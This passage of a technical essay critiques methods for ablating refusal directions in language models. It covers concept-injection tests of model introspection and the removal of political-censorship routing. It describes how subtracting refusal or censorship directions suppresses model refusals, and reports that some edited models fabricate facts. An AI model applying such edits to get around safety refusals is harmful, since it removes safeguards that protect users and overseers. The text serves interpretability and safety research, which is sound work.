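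The cosine between two directions is a poor guide to whether they share content. Unrelated directions usually have a cosine close to zero, but chance cosines are much larger when activations vary along only a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models at the last template token, where researchers often read the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for refusal and moral judgement had a cosine of 0.32, which looks like overlap but is below the 95th percentile for chance, 0.42.

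### Activations outside the usual range

An edit can also produce activations that the model never has in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show the problem in a small invented network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units takes an activation of four numbers and outputs

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

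Class A has the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit outputs zero for all four. The difference in means, A minus B, is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class B activation gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$, and the unit then outputs 0.5. The network now chooses class A, but only because of a unit that no real member of class A activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the vector had reproduced the network's normal mechanism.

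This example adds a vector, but ablation carries the same risk when a projection of zero is outside the model's normal range. Grant and colleagues also examined three common kinds of intervention in real models, and in each case the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others have no visible effect in one context but change the output in another, so an edit that passes a check on everyday instructions may still cause unintended changes in answers to questions about inner states.

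Researchers can repeat the test with the projection set to its mean on harmless prompts, or to its value on the matching untreated prompt. If the result appears only when the projection is zero, it may be an artefact. This check can miss some artefacts, because two values can each be ordinary but never occur together. For example, if a class's activations fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

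An ablation can also subtract too much. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how models handle politically sensitive questions by subtracting $\alpha$ times the component along a direction. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component, as in ordinary ablation, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses its sign. The weakest setting tested on Qwen3-8B was $\alpha = 2$, and most refusal persisted there. Refusal stopped only at a setting that made the component several times its original size in the opposite direction, and replies became less coherent at the strongest setting. Frank calls this ablation, but the results show how the model responds to a strong push against the direction, which may differ from how it behaves without the component.

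### Later layers that compensate

An unchanged result can be misleading because the rest of the network may compensate for the edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt and measured the score of the intact model's most likely token. A later attention layer then contributed more to that score, and some late MLP layers that normally lower it lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the score.

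Their simplest illustration has an input $u$, a component $x$ that normally equals $u$, and a backup $f$:

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the intact system, $x$ supplies the whole output, $y$. If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies the output instead, and $y$ doesn't change. The unchanged result wrongly suggests that $x$ is unimportant in the intact system.

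Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, and the model predicted the next token better than before. They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length before the model computes its token scores. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller length amplifies what remains.

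For directional ablation, the size of this amplification follows from geometry. If the activation has cosine $\cos\theta$ with the removed direction, its length falls by the factor $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$. When the model normalises by length, the remaining parts grow by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}}.$$

The factor is 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3 and 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6. At 0.6, an ablation just before the output would raise a log-odds gap of 1 to 1.25 even if the gap had nothing to do with refusal, making it look as though refusal had been suppressing the effect. If the increase disappears when researchers rescale the edited activation to its original length, normalisation caused it.

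Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, these additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing part of what a layer writes may therefore reduce what the next layer takes away, even without a special backup mechanism.

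Nobody knows how much later layers compensate for a refusal ablation. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and left open whether removing individual directions has the same effect. Removing a direction at every layer stops later layers from writing along it again, but they can still produce refusal through other directions. Researchers can look for this by measuring how much each later layer contributes to the log-odds of refusal before and after the edit. They should also check whether the projections on other refusal directions rise.

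### Pathways the model does not normally use

An effect that disappears after an ablation can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that an intervention on a direction can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway. Their toy network maps a number $x$ to the activation $(x,\ 0,\ x)$, then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

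Makelov and colleagues patched along the direction $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. If the input is 1, the activation is $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$. Replacing its component along this direction with the component from a run with input 5 changes the activation to $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$. The output becomes $4 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5.

Ablation misleads in the same way. With input 5, the activation is $(5,\ 0,\ 5)$ and its component along the direction is $(2.5,\ 2.5,\ 0)$. Subtracting that component leaves $(2.5,\ -2.5,\ 5)$, and the output is $-5 + 5 = 0$, so the effect of the input has disappeared. But ablating only the first coordinate, or only the second, leaves the output at 5. Ablating the mixed direction has an effect because it changes the second coordinate by an amount that depends on the first, which carries the input.

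In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by discarding the part that later computation ignores and checking whether the effect survived. Wu and colleagues applied that test to the third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only 20 per cent of the effect survived, so the test would wrongly rule it out. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In GPT-2's MLP layers, the patches produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent right.

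The objection to the test seems right. The disagreement about the toy network is harder to settle, because the network's output can also be written as $x - x + x$, where the mixed direction contributes $+x$, the perpendicular direction $(1,\ -1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$, and the third coordinate contributes $+x$. On this reading, the mixed direction does have an effect, which the perpendicular direction normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that real networks contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. On either reading, the ablation removed the effect of the input by changing two coordinates that the output did not need.

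Refusal ablations have two partial protections against this problem. They act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less common. Most also use a difference in means, which can't include an idle coordinate of this kind because the coordinate's average is the same in both sets of prompts. In the toy network, the difference in means points along $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$. Directions found by optimisation, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues, lack this second protection.

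Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how far optimisation can exaggerate an effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction so that patching it would change the model's verdict on a film review. At the last state before the output, patching this direction moved the log-odds about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must normally move the log-odds the other way. Under certain conditions, their theory predicts no such excess for a difference in means.

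Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the entire activation from one run to the other as a reference. If copying everything at a given place leaves the outcome unchanged but copying one direction changes it, copying that direction has produced an effect that the model doesn't produce there by itself. A study of refusal could run this check between treated and untreated prompts. The check would miss some cases, since in the toy network copying the whole activation and copying the mixed direction both give 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only patching in base models, so their figures provide little evidence of how large the problem is for ablation in chat models.

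### When some refusal remains

An unchanged effect is weak evidence against refusal as the cause if the model still refuses. Suppose a treatment raises reports of an inner state from 10 to 40 per cent purely by weakening refusal, and without any refusal the rate would be 60 per cent in both conditions. Refusal therefore lowers the rate by 50 points in untreated trials and 20 in treated ones. An edit that removes 40 per cent of that reduction in each condition raises the rates to 30 and 48 per cent. The gap between conditions falls only from 30 to 18 points, although refusal explains all of it.

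With 100 replies in each condition of each model, a test at the 5 per cent level would miss that 12-point fall nearly three times out of four. A null result should be reported with a confidence interval for the change in the gap and the share of refusal that the edit removed on the same questions.

That share has to be measured on the kind of refusal being tested. When Khindkar and Povarova disabled the features linked to harmful content, the phrase count for questions about the model itself stayed at 100 per cent. Disabling the features linked to those questions left refusals of harmful requests at 95 per cent. If a researcher disabled only the harmful-content features and the model still denied having feelings, the result would be almost no evidence about whether refusal causes the denial. Refusals that have turned into deflections also need to be counted as remaining refusals.

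An edit can reduce the refusal rate to zero without removing the refusal signal, by weakening it to below the threshold at which the model refuses.

### Withheld answers and invented ones

When an edited model answers a question that the intact model refused, the intact model may not have been withholding that answer, because the edited model may have made it up. Frank removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models and tested them on 32 sensitive prompts. Three of the models then gave accurate factual answers, but the fourth made things up in 72 per cent of cases, for example by describing the wrong historical event.

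Frank's explanation is that this model stores factual knowledge together with the censorship mechanism, so that removing one damages the other. The model may also never have known the facts, or a push outside the normal range may have disrupted its recall. To distinguish these, researchers can ask the intact model for the same facts in a form that it doesn't refuse, such as a multiple-choice question or a passing detail in a question about something else:

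| Intact model, asked indirectly | Edited model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The intact model withheld the answer |
| Right | Wrong | The edit damaged recall |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model didn't know, and the edited model invents |
| Wrong | Right | A lucky guess, or the indirect question was a poor test |

The comparison needs many questions, because lucky guesses will put some questions in the wrong row. Most questions in Kazei's experiment with recent events would probably fall in the third row, since only about 7 per cent of the new answers were correct.

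The result of an ablation also depends on who judges the answers. Frank had a person and three AI judges sort replies into eight categories, including wrong event, wrong date, generic filler and partly factual. The AI judges agreed with the person only 54 to 57 per cent of the time. AI judges also reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did. If a judge mistook a fluent invention for an answer the model had been withholding, the ablation would seem to reveal far more than it did.

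Researchers can't look up whether a model's self-report is correct, but they can set the correct answer themselves by injecting a randomly chosen concept. A model with access to that concept should name it more often than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes other work in which models detected an injected concept but often named the wrong one. Researchers should therefore score detection and naming separately, since an edited model may correctly report that a concept was injected but make up which one it was.

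### Dependence, mediation and training history

Papers sometimes conclude that a model was trained to hide something because removing a direction changed its behaviour. That conclusion depends on two further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that the output currently depends on the direction. An ablation can support this by itself if it changes the outcome on new prompts, leaves capability intact and has a larger effect than matched control edits. Testing under one condition is enough. For example, if an edited model reports more inner states on a single set of questions, how often it reports them depends on something the edit removed.

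The second claim is that the direction mediates a treatment's effect. Supporting it requires both conditions and the mediation checks described earlier. The treatment must change the projection onto the direction in the intact model, and patching must reproduce some of the effect.

You can't tell from one finished model how training produced it, but checkpoints can help. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3-7B with a direction computed from the same two sets of requests in its base model. Their cosine was 0.155, above the 95th percentile for chance (0.070) but far below 1, the value for identical directions. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the earlier direction wasn't gradually turning into the later one.

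Post-training's general reorganisation of a model's activations could lower any such cosine, but it can't easily explain a figure as low as 0.155, because the directions for moral content still had a cosine of about 0.76 with their versions from before post-training. The base model was also unlikely to represent these requests as things to refuse, so its direction may mostly reflect their subject matter.

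This is good evidence that post-training built most of the refusal direction in that model. It doesn't show which training examples did so, or that examples of refusal made some other behaviour depend on the direction. For example, a model could learn to deny feelings from examples about its persona, and those denials could depend on a refusal direction that already existed.

The direct test would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same data, except that one copy's data would contain refusals where the other's contained answers. Researchers would then ablate the direction in both copies, with and without the treatment. If training on refusals created the dependence, the ablation should change the effect in the copy trained on refusals and leave it nearly unchanged in the other. None of the ablation studies described so far includes this comparison.

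### Agreement between interventions

Two interventions that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. Full ablation in the activations and full orthogonalisation of the weights are the same edit, so their agreement only confirms that the software works. Ablation to the harmless mean and patching from an untreated run avoid the main problem with setting a projection to zero. A direction computed from different prompts is less likely to contain the same unwanted content. Fine-tuning against refusal doesn't use a direction, though it may teach the model to agree more readily.

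Adding a direction tests less than removing it. Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes the token scores by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes in that activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, adding $v + v_0$ has approximately the same effect as adding $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that output alone can't reveal which vector represents a trait.

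In the paper's experiments on five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, two methods of finding a vector produced vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on behaviour were nearly the same. This supports the paper's mathematical argument less than it seems to, because when two vectors point in largely opposite directions and produce the same behaviour, one obvious possibility is that neither had much effect. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these experiments.

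It also applies less fully to ablation. Removing the component along $v'$ changes the scores by approximately

$$-\,Jv\;\frac{v'^{\mathsf T}x}{\|v'\|^2}.$$

The part $v_0$ no longer cancels out, because it affects how much the edit subtracts. Two vectors that have the same effect when added can therefore have different effects when removed. This may partly explain why Joad and colleagues could induce refusal with almost any of their 11 directions but reduced it very little by removing most of them.

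A dose-response curve, which shows how the effect changes as the edit gets stronger, can help rule out general damage, but a smooth curve doesn't show that the model normally uses the pathway. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, removing a share $s$ of the mixed direction gives the output $(1-s)\,x$, which is linear in $s$ even though the network doesn't normally use that pathway.

A more demanding version compares several directions. Suppose that removing each of three directions separately leaves 80, 40 and 10 per cent of refusals on the test questions. If refusal causes the effect, the gap should change more when fewer refusals remain, even if the direction that removes the most refusal disturbs the activations least. If the change in the gap instead grows with the size of the disturbance, the edits are probably changing the gap by damaging the model in general.

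## A test case: do models deny injected thoughts because they refuse?

Ablating refusal can help explain denials like the one in which a Claude model mentioned a calm ocean, because the researcher controls whether there is an injected thought to detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports such a test, mainly on Google's Gemma3-27B. The intact and edited models each answered both with and without an injection.

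### How concept injection works

*Concept injection*, which Lindsey introduced, adds a vector for a concept to the residual stream while the model answers a question about its own state. To get the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation $x_c$ just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation $\bar x$ for the same prompt with other words. Injection then changes an activation $x$ to $x'$:

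$$v_c = x_c - \bar x, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, v_c,$$

where $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

The *detection rate* is the share of injection trials in which the model claims to detect a thought. The *false positive rate* is the share of trials without an injection in which it does so. The detection rate minus the false positive rate is the total effect of the injection on the model's reports. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the public Claude models falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

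An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers no to, and yes answers did not become more common. Detecting an injected concept is also a harder test than naming it. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects anything unusual, but has no obvious connection to the word "yes".

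### What removing refusal changed

In Gemma3-27B, the researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. A second model judged the replies and counted a claim of detection only if the reply was coherent. At strength 2, the results were:

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Gap | Detected and named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.8% | 0.0% | 10.8 points | 4.6% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% | 56.5 points | 24.1% |

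If refusal had carried the effect of the injection, the gap would have closed. Instead it grew by 45.7 points, so refusal seems to hide the effect, which is called *masking*. Robins and Greenland's measure, the fraction of the effect that removing the intermediate variable would eliminate, comes out negative:

$$\frac{10.8 - 56.5}{10.8} \approx -4.2.$$

The 56.5 points only approximate the controlled direct effect at zero refusal, because the edit's strength varied between regions of the network and may have left part of the refusal component in place.

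The geometry of the concept vectors gives slight evidence that refusal is equally strong with and without an injection. The main axis along which the vectors differ also separates the concepts that the model detects from those it misses, and this axis is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction (cosine −0.09). Detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on a concept vector counteracting refusal. But an injection could still strengthen or weaken refusal in later layers, so the projection on the refusal direction should be measured there with and without an injection.

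### More willing to say yes, or better at noticing?

In log-odds, the result looks different. The edit raised the log-odds of a claim in injection trials by

$$\ln\frac{0.638}{0.362} - \ln\frac{0.108}{0.892} \approx 2.7.$$

Suppose the edit raised the log-odds by the same 2.7 when nothing was injected. A false positive rate that ended at 7.3 per cent would then have started at about 0.5 per cent. The observed rate of 0.0 per cent doesn't rule that out, because even 100 control trials without a false claim are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The figures are therefore consistent with an edit that made the model more inclined to say "yes" by the same amount in both conditions, without making it better at noticing injections.

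This would still be masking, because if the intact model had carried no signal of the injection, the same push towards "yes" would have raised both rates equally. But the ablation may have revealed a signal without strengthening it, and any other push towards "yes" might have had the same effect. Ablating a refusal direction could plausibly produce such a push, because Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting one tended to change "No" to "Certainly" on harmless requests.

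A correct name after "yes" is weak evidence that the model detected anything. The edit added 53 percentage points of detections, and 19.5 of those points, or 37 per cent, came with the correct name, compared with 43 per cent of detections in the intact model. The share would have fallen much further if the extra claims had been random guesses. However, once a model has said "yes" for any reason, the injected vector itself makes the right word more likely. When the researchers started the intact model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it named the concept correctly in 57.7 per cent of trials on a sample of 100 concepts at strength 4.

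The apparent gain also depends on the injection strength. The researchers compared the models at strength 2 because the edited one lost coherence at higher strengths. The intact model does better at strength 4, where its gap is 38.2 points. Measured against that, the edited model's gap of 56.5 points is a gain of about 18 points, down from 46 when both models are at strength 2.

Part of the gain could also come from the edit shortening the model's activations, which gives an injected vector more relative weight. This can't easily explain the whole result. To match the effect of doubling the injection strength, the edit would have to halve an activation's length, which requires the activation to have a cosine of 0.87 with the refusal direction. Even doubling the strength raises the intact model's detection rate only to about 38 per cent. The researchers also computed the concept vectors separately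 for each version of the model, so an injection at strength 2 may not be the same in both. This is a smaller concern, and injecting identical vectors into both versions would remove it.

### Four more models and a random direction

The researchers repeated the test with a simpler edit on Gemma3-27B and four more models: Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Ablation widened the gap in all five. At each model's best combination of injection layer and strength, the gain ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. These peaks overstate the typical effect. Averaged over the layers at strength 2, the gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

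Removing a random direction of matched magnitude left the gap at or below its original level in most settings. This makes it unlikely that any disturbance of the activations would raise detection, but it is a weak test of whether the edit pushes the model towards answering "yes". A better test of that would be to ask the edited model Lindsey's unrelated questions, with and without an injection. If the edit also made the model falsely answer "yes" to those questions, the rise in detection would need a more general explanation than refusal.

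The replications are weaker evidence than the main experiment in two ways. First, they estimated detection from the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", so they don't show whether the edited models would have written coherent reports. Second, each setting had 500 injection trials but only ten control trials. With a true false positive rate of 7.3 per cent, ten independent trials would produce no false claims 47 per cent of the time, and zero in ten is compatible with a rate as high as 26 per cent. Testing more layers and strengths doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because layer and strength make no difference when nothing is injected.

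The edits in these models were also mild. For each model, the researchers chose the weakest edit that got it to answer at least three of ten harmful requests, so much of its refusal may have remained. Removing refusal fully could increase the gains, but also the number of false positives.

### Does the edited model detect injections in the same way?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* first traced how the intact Gemma detects an injection, to check whether the edit had opened a pathway that the intact model never uses. The researchers used *transcoders*, separate networks that express each MLP's computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

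They found two groups of features. *Gate* features, in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. *Evidence carriers*, concentrated just after the injection layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates, which makes the model more likely to say "yes".

Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset fewer than 200 gate features to their no-injection values during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied gate values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the features that most strongly promote "yes" hardly changed detection. The model seems to detect an injection mainly by suppressing its default answer of "no".

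Removing refusal leaves much of this circuit in place. In the edited model, the strongest gate still turns off as the injection gets stronger, and the MLP in layer 45 still matters more than any other component. The base model shows neither pattern clearly. This is the best evidence that the edited model uses an ability the intact model already had.

It isn't conclusive, though. Some evidence carriers were less closely correlated with detection after the edit, and the researchers suggest that removing refusal may have opened other channels. They also analysed the edited model with transcoders trained on the intact one, and these transcoders can't represent features that exist only after the edit.

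The study also doesn't establish where refusal blocks the report, which leaves a gap in the masking account. If the gates still promote "no" in the edited model, the ablation must have raised detection by acting somewhere else, perhaps by changing how much the gates must be suppressed before the model answers "yes".

### Training models to affirm or deny inner states

The second intervention doesn't use a refusal direction. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models by preference optimisation on datasets of about 1,000 pairs, which differed only in what the preferred reply did that the rejected one didn't:

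| Dataset | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Affirms having feelings or experiences | Denies having them | Larger gap in four of five models |
| Functional analogue | Affirms something that plays the same role | Stresses that an AI differs from humans | Larger gap in all five |
| Emotive voice | Expresses surprise, awe or delight | Answers flatly and competently | More detections but many more false positives |
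| Hedging | Answers tentatively | Answers firmly | No effect |
| Random pairs | Preferred in a general dataset | Rejected in the same dataset | Less consistent than the affirming sets |

The results for the first two datasets are for strength 2. The false positive rate stayed near zero with both, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data often made models claim an injected thought whether or not there was one. The contrast between accepted and rejected replies therefore seems to matter as well as the content.

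The emotive dataset shows that a change in style alone can raise the detection rate, and that the false positives reveal this. The affirming datasets show a more specific effect of teaching the model not to deny. Gemma and Qwen gained the most and OLMo the least, and OLMo also gained the least from ablation. The two interventions have different weaknesses but gave consistent results, although OLMo may gain little simply because it detects few injections to begin with.

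The objection to the ablation also applies to this training. A near-zero false positive rate can hide a uniform push towards "yes" if the intact model started far below the threshold for making a false claim. The researchers also chose the injection layer and one training setting separately for each model. They held both fixed across datasets, so the comparison between datasets is more reliable than the size of any single gain.

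In the hedging dataset, the preferred replies were tentative, so it trained models to hedge more. The null result therefore doesn't show what would happen if researchers removed hedging. The rejected replies contained equal numbers of firm affirmations and firm denials, so that the dataset wouldn't also teach the model to say yes or no. The judge's instructions listed "I think I detect an injected thought" as an acceptable claim, so hedging a claim would not have lowered the measured rate. The experiment does show that a more tentative style by itself neither reveals nor hides detections.

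Another of the paper's findings gives some reason to test removing hedging as well. The direction that separates detected from undetected concepts is associated with words such as "facts" at one end and "confused" at the other. Pushing activations towards the detected end made Gemma's ordinary replies more assertive and less cautious. When the researchers replaced detected concepts' projections on this direction with those of undetected concepts, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. When they swapped everything except that projection, detection fell to 44.4 per cent, so assertiveness can explain only part of detection. Still, this direction is the closest thing in the study to the opposite of hedging, and nobody has ablated a hedging direction in this task.

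### Is the denial a refusal?

Calling the denial a refusal assumes that the direction involved in refusing harmful requests is also involved in denying inner states. The researchers computed this direction from harmful and harmless requests, following Arditi and colleagues, and tuned the edit on harmful requests. An advantage of this method is that they didn't pick the edit that raised detection most. But the assumption may be wrong, since Joad and colleagues found that refusals of questions that treat a model as human often persisted after the removal of a safety direction. The large rise in detection shows that the edit affected something relevant to these reports, but it doesn't show that the edit did so by reducing refusal.

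The denials don't look much like refusals. The paper prints three replies in which the intact Gemma missed an injection. In all three, the model begins with "No" but doesn't claim that language models have no thoughts. After an injection of "silk", it added that it "feels like a normal, empty starting point for a conversation". A model that describes how it feels isn't following a rule against claiming inner states. Three examples can't establish how common such replies are. A simple test would be to sort the intact model's denials into plain answers of "no" and statements that it has no thoughts to detect, then see which kind the ablation removes.

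The researchers also trained a single vector that stays in the model permanently, using injection trials in which the correct answer was "yes" or "no". It raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts left out of the training, with no false positives. The model's refusal rate on prompts that try to get around its safeguards hardly changed, falling from 10.0 to 9.4 per cent. This is further reason to separate denial from refusal, since weakening refusal is not the only way to get the model to report injected thoughts.

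The vector did not make the model more self-aware in general. With it, Gemma recognised text that someone else had written into its reply 16.1 per cent of the time, down from 36.3 per cent. Gemma also gave much shorter answers and was less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers. If an edit improves detection of injected thoughts, that improvement may also be specific to that task.

Lindsey's helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they falsely claimed to detect them, which suggests that refusal training can suppress detection. But the public versions of Opus 4 and 4.1, which do refuse, performed best overall, so refusal training evidently doesn't prevent detection in every model.

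### A signal that weakens before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that weakened before the output, which would fit masking. They injected a concept only during the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through traces in its stored activations for the earlier text. They then used the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-word probabilities as though that layer were the last. The probability of "yes" peaked at close to 100 per cent, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

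In Gemma, the gate features are also in the later part of the network and promote "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues regard them as a plausible counterpart, but they didn't look for the same features in Qwen. They offer three explanations for the late fall: post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, text in which a language model introspects may have been rare in pretraining, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". They tested none of these, and only the first could involve refusal.

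They use refusal more directly to explain why wording affected accuracy. The model was more accurate when asked whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" than when asked about an injected thought. The second question may trigger a trained denial that the first avoids. But the first question is also easier, because a model could report that an injected concept is salient without detecting any intervention. Ablating refusal would help separate these explanations. If trained denial is the cause, ablation should improve accuracy much more on the question about injected thoughts than on the one about salience, and the late fall in the "yes" signal should shrink.

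Such a test would need many control trials, because injection trials alone would not reveal false positives. The document on introspection that lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy did so largely by raising its false-positive rate to 97 per cent.

### One added direction under three prompts

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-27B with images. On each trial, the model had to name the main object in view, state whether the researchers had injected a thought and, if so, name it. A report counted as correct if the model answered "yes" and named the right concept without also listing it as something visible. With a plain grey image and the standard prompt, the model gave a correct report in 34.7 per cent of injection trials and made three false claims in 972 trials without an injection. Asking about the injection before the image reduced correct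 reports to zero.

To find out whether the information was still there, they built a direction from injection trials on half of the concepts. At layer 45, they subtracted the average activation in the trials that leaned towards "no" from the average in those that leaned towards "yes". They then added the result while the model answered questions about the other half. The direction had nothing to do with harmful requests, and its effect depended heavily on the prompt:

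| Prompt | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|
| Asks about the injection first | Correct reports rose from 0 to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 images |
| Standard | False alarms rose to 83% |
| Adapted from Lindsey's | "Yes" answers rose to 39%, but correct reports reached only 2.7% |

Under the first prompt, pushing the model along the direction had the intended effect of a refusal ablation, because the model gave correct reports that it would otherwise have withheld. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues call this withholding a closed "report gate". One false alarm in 12 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 38 per cent, so even this result needs more controls. Under the standard prompt, the model already gave many correct reports, and the same push mainly added false ones, such as "apple" and "happiness". With the adapted prompt, the model still listed the injected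 concept as a visible object in 49 per cent of trials, so the problem was where it placed the concept, and making it more willing to say "yes" didn't correct that.

These results make it harder to attribute the masking in Gemma specifically to refusal. A direction for saying "yes" can release correct reports under one prompt and manufacture reports under another, and ablating refusal could do the same if it partly pushes the model towards "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested seven wordings of its question on the intact Gemma, and one that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection. Repeating the refusal ablation under all seven wordings, with several hundred control trials for each and the "yes" direction for comparison, would show whether removing refusal releases detections that a general push towards agreement doesn't.

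## Tests on censorship, bias, knowledge questions and claims of experience

When researchers inject a thought into a model, they know whether it has anything to report. Questions about political history and technical facts also have known answers, so researchers can mark an edited model's new replies right or wrong. Bias audits have no answer key, but researchers can compare replies about two groups, whereas they can't check claims of experience in either way.

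### Political censorship

Some models from Chinese developers refuse or evade questions about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models may lack the facts, or they may have been trained to withhold them. Frank separates *detection*, in which the model's activations mark a topic as politically sensitive, from *routing*, the learned process that turns detection into a refusal, an approved narrative or a plain answer.

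Perfect separation by a linear classifier shows little here, as with refusal directions, because Frank's classifiers could also separate questions with randomly assigned labels. A better test is to train the classifier on five political topics and try it on a sixth. Accuracy on the sixth topic was 94 to 100 per cent in eight models, so these models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general category.

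The clearest sign of routing came from comparing answers in two languages, without editing the model. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English with accurate historical detail, but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain those refusals.

To remove the routing, Frank pushed activations against a political direction, the difference in mean activations between sensitive and control questions. In Qwen3-8B, pushing against a direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusal of those questions from about 100 per cent to zero. Using a direction computed from eight topics had a much smaller effect, which Frank reports as about 4 percentage points, although the printed rates, 23.6 and roughly 18.4 per cent, differ by about 5.

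Frank's explanation is that a direction averaged over many topics captures less of what matters for each one. This is plausible, but the two results come from different test questions, and refusal could have fallen by at most 23.6 points on the broader set. A fair comparison would apply both directions to the same questions. The smaller result is also barely distinguishable from noise, since it amounts to about four questions out of 72, and unrelated directions for sentiment, formality or no particular concept changed refusal by up to two questions.

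The larger result has its own weakness, since half of the eight Tiananmen questions served both to choose the edit's strength and to measure its effect. Frank reran the test with separate questions and found almost no refusals after the edit. But the unedited model hadn't refused any of those questions, so the rerun couldn't show that the edit removed refusals.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the prompts used to compute them. In an early layer of GLM-4-9B, the political direction had a cosine of 0.93 with the safety-refusal direction when Frank computed it from a narrow set of topics, and 0.16 when he used a broader set. For Yi-1.5-9B, eight pairs of safety prompts gave a cosine of 0.83 and 120 pairs gave 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. A censorship direction reported for a model is therefore specific to the set of prompts used to compute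 it.

What did the edited models say once they stopped refusing? Frank reports that three of four answered accurately. Human ratings of their replies show a smaller change:

| Replies from the three models (32 per condition) | Intact | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
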